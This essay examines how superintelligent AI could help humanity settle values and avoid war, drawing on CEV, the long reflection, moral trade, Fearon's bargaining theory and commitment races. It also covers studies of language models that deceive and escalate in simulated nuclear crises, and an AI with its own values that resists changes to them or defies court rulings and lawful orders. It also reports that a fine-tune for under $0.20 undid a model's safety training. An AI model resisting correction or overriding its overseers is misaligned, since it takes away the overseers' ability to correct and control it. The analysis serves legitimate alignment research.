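Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way for a superintelligence to serve everybody without its makers having to settle what is good. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. A superintelligence would work out humanity's volition in a similar way, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had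 "grown up farther together". It would act where those predicted wishes agreed.

He expected some predictions to be much shakier than others, and suggested three rough measures of this:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's later wishes are.
- Muddle is how far the wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would want a banana only if they didn't have one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

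In Yudkowsky's view, the more such disagreements there were, the more cautious the AI should be about making anything happen, though it could be more willing to prevent things. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people in the very distant future will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it shouldn't press anyone to eat them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

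The proposal assumes that reflection would lead people to agree on enough of the questions that matter. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea, the difficulty of building it and the possibility that human values don't converge. Yudkowsky himself thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everybody to discover. He was hopeful about moral progress, and pointed out that people alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus. But most of us judge that change by the values we hold now. It is good evidence that people can change their minds a great deal, and weaker evidence that they would all come to agree.

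In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he answered that the AI should leave alone any subject on which people's considered wishes conflict. If nearly everyone would want to stay alive but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. If the AI found no agreement on anything, even survival, he would suspect that its makers had defined people's volition badly.

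Letting people choose for themselves works for pizza toppings because one person's choice doesn't spoil anyone else's meal. It doesn't work for dividing up space, because if an AI didn't intervene, whoever launched first could take the galaxies. If people disagreed about how to treat digital minds and the AI let each of them do as they liked, some would mistreat those minds, which is the outcome their opponents want to prevent. Agreement therefore matters most on questions where people can't each go their own way, including how to divide the most valuable things.

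Arbital also considers a far worse case, in which 90% of people, even after full reflection, would choose a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests that the AI first work out everybody's considered wishes, then work out those of the people who contributed to building it, and use the second result only to approve or reject the first. If the contributors' wishes are against the first result, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' wishes are against that result too, the AI would shut down.

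This would protect digital minds if the contributors cared about them, and it might do the opposite if they didn't. It also gives the builders a veto that nobody else has. If the AI did shut down, people would have to settle the question themselves, perhaps with less time than before.

Someone would also have to decide whose wishes to count. Arbital recommends everybody now alive, largely because this group is simple to agree on and includes everyone who could object. A reader replied that others might prefer to include the dead or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. The reader also found equal weights an odd way to avoid conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The AI can't resolve this by consulting people's considered wishes, because it first needs to know whose wishes to consult. If it starts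 with the living, they would be the ones to decide, after reflection, whether to include others.

People might still find it easier to agree on a method than on its result. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but trust the same kind of experiment to settle it. People would do best to agree on the method before anyone knows who will gain from it, as with agreements to share power.

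### The long reflection

People could also do the reflecting themselves. In 2018 MacAskill described a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it wants to do with the future before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. He imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview that year he suggested it might last a million years. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord made it the second of three stages, after humanity makes itself safe from existential catastrophe and before it sets out to achieve its full potential.

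For this to work, somebody has to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps in the meantime. That might need something close to a world government, and one strong enough to do the job could become permanent. Robin Hanson, who criticized the idea in 2021, also worried that people might grow so used to the arrangement that they never ended it. A society that forbids large changes may also be a poor place to discover what is worth wanting. People who are certain they will never change their minds have little reason to wait and some reason to break the rules.

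The reflection might also end without agreement. Its organisers could prepare for this by setting a time limit, or by continuing only while people were still changing their minds because of each other's arguments. They would need to agree at the start on a rule for dividing space between the groups that still disagreed.

Some people now expect superintelligence to make the reflection much shorter, because it could produce thousands of years' worth of arguments in a few weeks. Torges has the impression that people in the field take seriously the idea that the reflection might last only weeks or months. He objected to this idea in November 2026, distinguishing learning, which is coming to hold more accurate beliefs, from what he called becoming, which is a change in what a person values and how they make decisions. He accepts that AI can speed up learning enormously, and he expects most people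 to defer to AI on matters of fact before long.

People can't become different just by being told how they would turn out. Suppose an AI simulates a man's life a million times and tells him that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person. He has learned something about himself, but he still wants revenge, because the change would have come from years of experience he hasn't had.

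The AI also can't save a person time by predicting his choice. If he would have made the same choice without hearing the prediction, the prediction hasn't helped him decide. If he makes that choice because he heard the prediction, the AI has decided for him. And if he would reject any choice the AI predicted, the AI can't give him a correct prediction.

He could instead tell an AI to act for him, but he would first have to choose whether it should serve his present values, the values he would have after thousands of years of reflection, or the moral truth, even if he hated it. In his essay for Forethought, Torges concludes that people can finish the reflection in months only by handing almost all of it to AI. He expects that their future selves would by then seem extremely alien to them, and people today would have to live in a world designed to suit those future selves.

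Torges is probably right that reaching a conclusion is different from being told it. His view that reaching one must take about a human lifetime is less convincing. If people could live as digital minds running a thousand times faster than a brain, they could go through 10,000 years of reflection in ten years. They would first have to decide whether to become digital minds and whether whoever came out at the end would still be the same person, and by Torges's own reasoning, an AI couldn't decide that for them.

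People might also change faster with better help. Torges thinks AI could act as a mentor, coach or friend, and a good mentor can do a lot in a year. But it is hard to tell an AI that helps people become wiser from one that gradually persuades them to want what its makers want. People will probably approve of the result either way, because they will judge it by their new values. He therefore thinks people would have to judge such an AI by its methods and the quality of the relationship.

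A parliament can pass a decent law against cruelty to AI systems without first changing anyone's character, and it can usually amend the law later. His argument matters most for irreversible choices, such as how to divide the galaxies or whether to hand the future to an AI.

### Hidden agreement and moral trade

There may be fewer disputes about values than there seem to be, because some rest on mistakes that people make about themselves. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. If Fred understood his own motives, he would be horrified by his plan. A superintelligence that knew people well could help them notice such mistakes, if they wanted to know.

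Other disagreements rest on facts about the world. Suppose 60% of voters support the death penalty, and half of those supporters would change their minds if they learned that it doesn't prevent murders. If an AI convincingly showed this, support would fall to 30%, and the country might settle a question that had looked purely moral.

Better information can also create disputes. Two people may both oppose legal rights for AI, one because he thinks AI can't feel anything and the other because she thinks only humans matter. Their agreement would end if a superintelligence showed that some AI systems do feel. I see no general reason to expect new facts to end more disputes than they start, though they will probably end many current disputes.

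Groups that still disagree may be able to make a deal in which each side gives up something that matters little by its own values in return for something that matters more. Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 paper. AI should be good at finding such deals because it could examine far more possible terms than human negotiators can.

Suppose two groups each control 100 galaxies. One wants as many good lives as possible. The other wants as little suffering as possible and needs only 20 galaxies for its own people. The first group can fill its galaxies with digital minds, but the method that uses the fewest resources per mind leaves 1% of them in misery. The first group thinks the good lives justify this misery. A more careful method prevents the misery but supports 10% fewer minds per galaxy. The second group offers 30 of its galaxies if the first group uses the careful method everywhere.

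Counting the number of minds that one galaxy supports by the cheap method as one unit, the trade works out like this:

| | Without the trade | With the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies the first group fills | 100 | 130 |
| Good lives there | 99 units | 117 units |
| Lives of misery there | 1 unit | none |
| Galaxies the second group keeps | 100 | 70 |

Both groups do better by their own values, though neither has persuaded the other. The first group would gain from any offer of more than 10 galaxies, since 110 galaxies filled by the careful method support the same 99 units of good lives. The second could spare up to 80, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. A superintelligence could work out the careful method and help the second group check that the first was using it.

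Some people wouldn't trade at all. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to own a person will not accept a small amount of slavery in return for more galaxies. A group that wants everyone to follow its religion wants something others can't give up without losing their identity.

Bargaining can also reward people for threatening to do harm. The first group might claim to be planning an even crueller method so that it gets more in return for giving it up. A 2023 note on Arbital describes an extreme version of this problem, which Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. In this version, if people fail to agree, a lottery picks one person to rule the future. If 1% of people really want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, which is slightly worse than having no future at all. They would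 therefore do better to let the 1% use all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

The outcome thus depends heavily on where the bargaining starts. In the galaxy example, the second group had something to offer only because it already controlled 100 galaxies. If the first group had reached all 200 first, the second would have had nothing to trade, and the first would have had no reason to use the careful method. A superintelligence could find the best deal from any starting point, but if people disagree about fairness, it can't find a starting point that they all consider fair. They would have to negotiate one, preferably before anyone owns the galaxies.

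## Rival powers that each have an aligned AI adviser

If the US and China each had a superintelligent adviser that was honest with its own government and completely loyal to it, someone who makes the deferral argument would expect the two governments to avoid a war that neither wants, because their advisers could show them how much they would lose. That is plausible if countries fight because their leaders are ignorant or foolish, but less plausible if war can be a reasonable gamble for a government that has made no mistake.

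### Why reasonable governments fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree on the final settlement beforehand and skip the fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. He accepts that some leaders are irrational, and that others start wars because soldiers and citizens pay the price. But he argues that even rational governments acting for their whole country can fail to make peace, for three possible reasons:

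- Private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate or hide them.
- Inability to commit. Both sides would prefer a deal to a war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and nobody can make it keep its word.
- Indivisible stakes. Both sides want something that they can't split.

Two countries in a dispute should normally be able to find a peaceful deal that both prefer to war. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 and a war would cost each side 0.1. If country A would win with probability 0.6, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to country B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, both prefer deals that give A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Such deals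 always exist if war costs something, the stakes can be divided, and neither side is risk-seeking.

Good advisers would help both sides find this range. Mutual overconfidence can keep them from seeing it, just as it could prevent a deal between rivals in the race to superintelligence. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, blamed many wars on this shared optimism and thought it came from moods with no basis in fact. Two superintelligent advisers with the same information should make nearly the same forecast. If most wars begin because leaders misjudge facts that are available to them, aligned AI could prevent most wars.

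### A loyal adviser may recommend a gamble

Now suppose B is either weak or strong, and A doesn't know which. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.6 and a strong B with probability 0.3. A weak B will accept any demand up to 0.7. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will accept demands only up to 0.4. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, and has two sensible options.

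| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong | Expected value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | War, worth 0.2 to A | 0.6 |

A's loyal adviser recommends demanding 0.7, which carries a 20% risk of war. The adviser has made no error and has done what an intent-aligned AI should do. It would give the same advice whenever the chance that B is weak is above 40%.

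B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same. A weak B gets 0.3 if A makes the larger demand and 0.6 if A makes the smaller one, so a successful bluff would gain it 0.3, and its loyal adviser would help it bluff. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because Germany's leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

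Better intelligence about B can make war less likely or more likely. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is weak, and its adviser can find evidence that will leave it either 95% or 35% sure. These must average out to 80%, so the evidence will leave A 95% sure three times in four. A will make the larger demand only in those cases, and the risk of war will fall from 20% to about 4%. But if A starts out only 30% sure that B is weak, it makes the safe demand without new evidence, and there is no risk of war. If the adviser finds evidence that leaves A either 60% or 10% sure, A will make the larger demand in the 60% case, and the overall risk of war rises to 16%. A gains on average in both examples, so a loyal adviser would look for the evidence each time. Only conclusive evidence would be sure to prevent war.

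B might be unable to provide that proof without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because Russia would not have believed mere claims, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A superintelligent adviser might well have told Japan's leaders to keep this information secret.

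So far, the calculation has counted all of A's costs. If A's leader bears none of them and the adviser serves only the leader, the larger demand is worth 0.62 to the leader, who will make it whenever the chance that B is weak exceeds 25%. Neither adviser counts the damage to other countries. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether one superintelligence or several would be better for humanity, warns that even if many superintelligences are aligned, long and pointless warfare between them could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

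### When a deal would not last

Even if A and B know everything about each other, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, this can lead to war. A and B share an income of 1 a year for the next ten years. A war would cost each side 1, and the winner would take all the income from then on. Each side would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year A will have superintelligence, which would raise its chance to 90%.

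If B attacks now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning ten years of income, worth 1 a year, and the war costs it 1, so it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B waits, A can give it at most this year's whole income, worth 1. By next year B's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1, and a war would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 to it, so A could demand all the remaining income and B would have to accept. B therefore attacks, even though the two advisers agree on every number and an even split for ten years would have given each side 5. A would gladly promise the even split now, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence. Fearon points out that a declining power in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack.

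The race to superintelligence is similar. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a better than even chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage over the rest. Rivals could not count on that country to keep a treaty, so they might prefer to attack before it succeeds. They may also have missed their chance to agree to share the gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of these deals depend on neither side knowing who will win.

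Weapons that favour whoever strikes first also make peace harder to keep. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, perhaps because a surprise cyberattack could disable the other side's data centres. If each side would also lose a tenth of the value of what they are disputing by fighting, A will hold back only if its share is above 0.65, and B will hold back only if A's share is below 0.55. No division satisfies both, so at least one side always has reason to attack. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. In 1914 Europe's leaders strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because there are fewer deals that both sides would keep.

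Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least persuasive of the three causes. Countries can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. An AI adviser could suggest any of these immediately. But as Clifton (2022) notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the loser of a lottery has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. Powell (2006) similarly concluded that countries fight over indivisible stakes because they cannot commit to a settlement. So an adviser can design a fair lottery, but the countries still need some way to make the loser accept the result.

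### Committing before the other side does

AI might make promises more binding, because a developer can write a commitment into a system and show others the code. But this could cause a different kind of conflict. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. So each driver wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

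Rival AI systems could do something similar while only trying to protect themselves from bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each change their own code to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness by different formulas from bargaining theory. One uses the Nash solution, which picks the division that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

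Suppose two countries are dividing 120 places for satellites. Country A could use all of them, but B could use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each country 60, because that split gives the largest product of the two shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 80 and B 40, so that each has two-thirds of what it could use. If A's AI has committed itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B's to the Nash solution, A's will claim 80 places and B's 60, which is 20 more than are available. Each AI will regard the other's claim as bullying and punish it, even though both rules are respectable and either would have been better than the fight.

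Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that even a superintelligence might make a disastrous commitment, because it is under pressure to commit early, before it has thought things through. It gains by committing early because a commitment influences only those who learn of it before making their own. He isn't certain the problem is a big one, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome. His argument is weaker for an AI that only gives advice, because a human leader can still back down.

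But leaders might choose to give up that freedom. A 2025 study by Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A president who wants a rival to believe a threat might therefore ask the AI to make it automatic, and an intent-aligned system would do so.

Rivals could reduce the danger by agreeing that no commitment takes effect for a month and that each side may withdraw its own after seeing the other's. Clifton discusses the more unusual idea of building an AI that takes threats to do something harmless as seriously as threats against what its owner values. If a rival threatened to run a simulation of clouds, for instance, the AI would bargain as though the rival had threatened a city, but carrying out the threat would destroy nothing important. The rival would have to be convinced that the AI really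 had such a goal. Both remedies work best if the rivals agree on them before either has committed to anything.

### Conflicts that nobody in charge wanted

Clifton's essay is part of a series he published with Martin and DiGiovanni through the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause very bad outcomes. They ask whether intent alignment is enough to prevent conflict that nobody in charge of the AI systems would, on careful reflection, have endorsed when deploying them. This question excludes cases where a government knowingly accepts a 20% risk of war. They regard wars that leaders want as a problem of human motives, which technical work on AI can't solve.

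An intent-aligned AI could start a war that its leaders don't want, but only if two things went wrong. First, the AI would have to lack some ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstand what its overseers want in a conflict. Second, asking them would have to fail to prevent the mistake. Suppose a government would never accept any risk of nuclear war, but its AI has concluded from the government's tough speeches that a small risk is acceptable. Normally the AI would ask before acting, but it might be unable to if an attack had cut its communications. Or it might ask and get a bad answer because months of its own advice had unintentionally distorted what the government wanted.

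The need for both failures is reassuring, but they probably aren't independent. An AI that has to act within seconds is more likely to misjudge its overseers and less likely to have time to consult them. If each failure had a 10% chance in a given crisis, both would occur in only 1% of crises if they were independent, but more often if time pressure made both more likely.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also consider whether people could leave all this work to aligned AI. They accept much of the case for waiting, and want people to put off questions that AI could soon answer faster and focus on using AI assistants to reduce conflict. They still think work should start now, because early AI systems might make damaging commitments or develop bad habits of reasoning that spoil their later thinking about bargaining. AI might also become dangerously misaligned before it can help much with the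 research.

One proposal in the series is a manual for the people who oversee AI systems, describing which kinds of reasoning about threats and commitments to encourage and which to stop. Another is for developers to avoid training that rewards spite. If a developer repeatedly keeps whichever of several competing AI systems scores highest, a system can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. These suggestions rest more on theory than on experiments with powerful AI, and the series, by its own account, gives few concrete cases. But they would take few resources, and people need them most when AI first becomes able to start a serious conflict, before its advice on avoiding one is trustworthy.

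### How language models behave in simulated crises

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. AI may still affect those decisions by analysing a crisis and suggesting options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The two players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

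The models deceived each other and reasoned in detail about what the opponent believed. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. A government that tested an adviser only in exercises without deadlines could therefore be badly misled about how the adviser would behave in a real crisis.

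This is weak evidence about aligned advisers. Payne's models played leaders, so nobody could overrule them, and there were only 21 games. Each game also ended with a winner and a loser, decided by a knockout or by the final balance of status, so the games are a poor test of whether AI systems can find a settlement both sides prefer to war. The games do show that models can reason cleverly about an opponent and still escalate, so strategic skill alone doesn't produce peace.

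In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to recommend an action in 151 expert-written scenarios, and varied which country the models were advising. Each model answered every version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

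The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation (58%), but also the highest share recommending the use of nuclear weapons (1.9%). Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and suggested a nuclear strike made three models choose those options more often.

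The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A leader who asked once could not know whether asking again would bring different advice. Touchent, whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

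Jensen and colleagues don't treat any answer as correct, so their results can't show which model gives the best advice. A single multiple-choice question also leaves out the back-and-forth of a crisis. Newer models have surpassed the ones used in both studies, and a superintelligence might be far more consistent. But governments that use models like these would get advice that depends on how the question is worded and which company sold them the model. Their rivals could also test any publicly sold model to learn how it tends to react.

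### How AI could help rivals make peace

AI systems could negotiate in ways that human diplomats can't. Clifton suggests that two systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. Each copy would then report only the information the two sides needed to reach a deal. With such systems in 1904, Japan's copy could have shown its plans to Russia's copy, and both could have reported that the war would be close without revealing why. If either side could have deleted both copies afterwards, Japan's plans would have stayed secret.

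Rival countries can come to share information about their strength even without a mediator. If a strong country can prove its strength easily and safely, its rivals will assume that any country that stays silent is weak. This gives all but the weakest a reason to prove their strength. This reasoning fails when the proof would reveal a weakness or a military secret, which is when letting copies of the AI advisers inspect each other would be most useful.

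A trusted AI mediator could use what it learned to propose terms, but it would have to know what each side would get without its help, as well as what looks fair. In the example with a weak or strong B, it might seem fair to give A a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. A would then get 0.54 on average, and its adviser would reject the terms because demanding 0.7, at the risk of war, is worth 0.6 on average. If the mediator instead proposed 0.69 against a weak B and 0.35 against a strong one, A would get about 0.62 on average, and either kind of B would do better than under A's risky demand. Both sides can gain because the agreement avoids a war that would have wasted 0.2 in one case out of five.

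AI might also help countries keep their promises. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. The essay on AI competition suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Moral trades between groups with different values would need similar guarantees that each side will keep its word.

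These tools could do harm before they became reliable. Clifton warns that leaders might issue more threats if they became slightly better at making credible commitments. Openness can also alarm a rival that had underestimated its opponent.

He also gives three reasons why AI systems may fail to use such tools in time. Building a more transparent successor could take so long that the country falls behind in the race. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other well enough to avoid one. Some facts about a country's willingness to fight may be too complicated for any rival to check. The first two reasons matter most during the transition to superintelligence and might later disappear if nobody has started a war by then.

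### What rivals need before they can trust these tools

These tools face the same obstacle as MacAskill's proposal for AI systems that enforce a treaty, because each country would have to verify the goals of the other's systems. Inspectors would need access to data centres and probably some way to check which model was running on which chips.

Disagreements over inspections have limited treaties before. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections on each other's territory. Both governments wanted fewer tests and had capable experts to advise them. Countries did not sign a treaty against all nuclear explosions until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

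A mediator also needs the trust of both sides. China would be unlikely to accept an AI mediator trained by an American company, even a fair one. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that no AI can fill this role because it won't have the consent of everyone affected, which only democratic procedures can provide. The essay also predicts that AI systems serving rival people will act too fast for existing human ways of settling disputes.

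The point about speed is strong, but consent doesn't always require democracy. In 1979 Argentina and Chile, both under military rule, accepted the Pope as mediator after they had nearly gone to war over islands near Cape Horn. They signed a peace treaty in 1984, when Argentina had an elected government. The Pope could step in because both countries already knew and respected the Church. An AI mediator would need to earn a similar reputation before a crisis, and it wouldn't get one automatically by being more intelligent.

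Rivals could start with disputes in which a mistake would do little damage, such as fishing quotas. Experts from both sides could jointly build an AI mediator and compare its proposals with those of human negotiators. The rivals could also practise inspecting each other's less sensitive AI systems, and agree on how long an AI must wait for human approval before it responds to an apparent attack. Part of this work could wait for better AI, which might design inspection methods far faster than people can. But a government can't tell during a crisis whether a new method is a safeguard or a trick by its rival unless its own experts have had time to test it.

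## AI that follows instructions and AI that acts on its own values

The loyal adviser that told country A to make the larger demand and accept a 20% risk of war did what intent alignment requires. An AI with good values of its own might count country B's losses as heavily as A's. Such an AI would advise A to make the smaller demand, because war would waste 0.2 of the prize and a 20% risk of it destroys 0.04 on average. The deferral argument is stronger for this kind of AI, because the AI doesn't need a wise ruler to put it to good use. But A would get 0.4 by following its advice and 0.6 by following the loyal adviser's, so A's government has a reason to prefer the loyal adviser.

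### What each kind of AI is trying to do

Many researchers still use Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user prefers them to oranges is still aligned. The definition also doesn't require the person to want anything good, so an AI that tries to help a thief steal is aligned with the thief.

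Seth Herd, who writes about aligning AGI, uses "personal intent alignment" for AI that follows instructions or does what particular people want in the short term. He adds "personal" because some researchers use "intent alignment" for anything that fits human intentions in the broadest sense. He uses "value alignment" to mean building an independent AGI whose values are close enough to humanity's to satisfy us. Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more is one version of value alignment.

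Herd thinks people disagree about how hard alignment is partly because they confuse the two kinds of AI. People who consider alignment fairly achievable are mostly thinking of AI that follows instructions, while their critics are often thinking of AI that runs things by itself. Officials who consult both groups hear very different odds, and he expects them to pick whichever expert supports their existing bias.

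An AI's values are separate from its authority. A value-aligned AI might only give advice, and a dictator could put an obedient AI in charge of a country. The deferral argument can omit premise 4 only if the AI has both good values and the authority to act on them.

### Why developers may begin with obedience

Herd thinks value alignment would be better almost by definition, but that intent alignment is probably easier and safer to try first. An AI whose goal is to follow instructions needs only to understand roughly what its user means, as today's language models already do, so nobody has to define human values for it. No human wholeheartedly wants just what somebody else wants, but Herd sees nothing incoherent in a mind that does.

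People can also correct an AI that follows instructions by telling it to explain its goals, check with them before it acts, or shut down while they change it. If it misreads 10% of its instructions and each round of correction removes half the remaining errors, it will misread about 0.3% after five rounds. Correction works only if people notice the errors, which gets harder as AI becomes more capable than the people checking it. Herd accepts that a value-aligned AI might improve too, since one that roughly shared human values would want to learn exactly what they are. But an AI with values of its own has a reason to resist people who want to change them, because after the change it would achieve less of what it now cares about.

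Herd hopes people can later use an instruction-following superintelligence as a collaborator in building a value-aligned one. His main worry is that, in the meantime, intent alignment leaves fallible and selfish people in charge of AI with immense destructive power. A world where rivals each have such AI, and each AI can improve itself, looks highly dangerous to him, though not certainly fatal.

He also expects the people who run AI projects to choose obedient AI whatever its merits, because everyone prefers their own values to the average of humanity's. This is a problem for the later part of his plan, when a superintelligence offers to help these leaders give up control, because they will probably still prefer their own values. Rulers have sometimes given up power voluntarily, as George Washington did twice, but the plan depends on whoever is in charge doing so.

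### Three designs and three premises

This comparison covers three kinds of AI. An obedient AI does whatever one person or group wants. A rule-bound AI follows instructions unless they break fixed rules that its users can't change. A value-aligned AI acts on its own good values and has enough authority to carry out its decisions.

| Design | Premise 3: it arrives before people must decide | Premise 4: the powerful ask for its help and act on it | Premise 5: only questions that advice can answer remain |
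|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Fails for early decisions | Depends entirely on the principal | Fails when principals want incompatible things |
| Rule-bound | Fails for early decisions, including what the rules are | Still needed, but the AI refuses the worst requests | Fails for disputes the rules don't cover |
| Value-aligned, with authority | Fails for early decisions, including which values it has | Not needed | People needn't agree once it acts, but somebody must first choose its values |

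If a farm minister asks an obedient AI for cheaper pork, it designs more efficient cages. A rule-bound AI does the same unless its rules protect animals. A value-aligned AI that cared about pigs could end factory farming without persuading the minister, but the people who gave it that concern would have made the decision for every voter who wanted cheap pork. If they had instead given it values that gave pigs no weight, the cages would stay, and no later minister could remove them.

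Fixed rules give some protection against a ruler who wants to misuse AI, as long as that ruler can't remove them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A government that holds its own copy of a model could presumably do the same more thoroughly. Developers might prevent this by building an AI that protects its rules or values from anyone who tries to alter them, but that would also stop a parliament from correcting a mistake in those values.

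Value alignment would remove some conflicts between countries, since two AIs with the same values would have little to fight about. But if the US and China each built an AI with its own national values, the AIs could face the same bargaining problems as the two governments, and no human on either side could stop them.

### The Constitution and the president

A rule can leave a lot open, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. It was unclear whether the president had that power. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he did not, and the government gave the mills back.

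Suppose AI had run the takeover. An obedient AI would have seized the mills, and would have kept them after the Court's ruling if Truman had told it to. A value-aligned AI would have considered whether the country was better off with the government running the mills. If it thought so, it might have kept them despite the ruling. It might also have refused a lawful order that it considered unwise.

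A rule-bound AI would have had to estimate the chance that the order was unconstitutional and compare it with some limit. Let *p* be that chance, and suppose that carrying out an unconstitutional order is *k* times as bad as refusing a lawful one. Refusing is better when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

Suppose obeying an unlawful order is *k* times as bad as refusing a lawful one. If *k* is 9, the AI should refuse once the chance that the order is unlawful passes 10%. But if the president orders it to shoot down incoming missiles, refusing a lawful order could be much worse than obeying an unlawful one. If *k* is a quarter in that case, the AI should obey unless the chance is above 80%. No single threshold suits every order, so someone has to specify which mistakes are worse before the AI goes into service.

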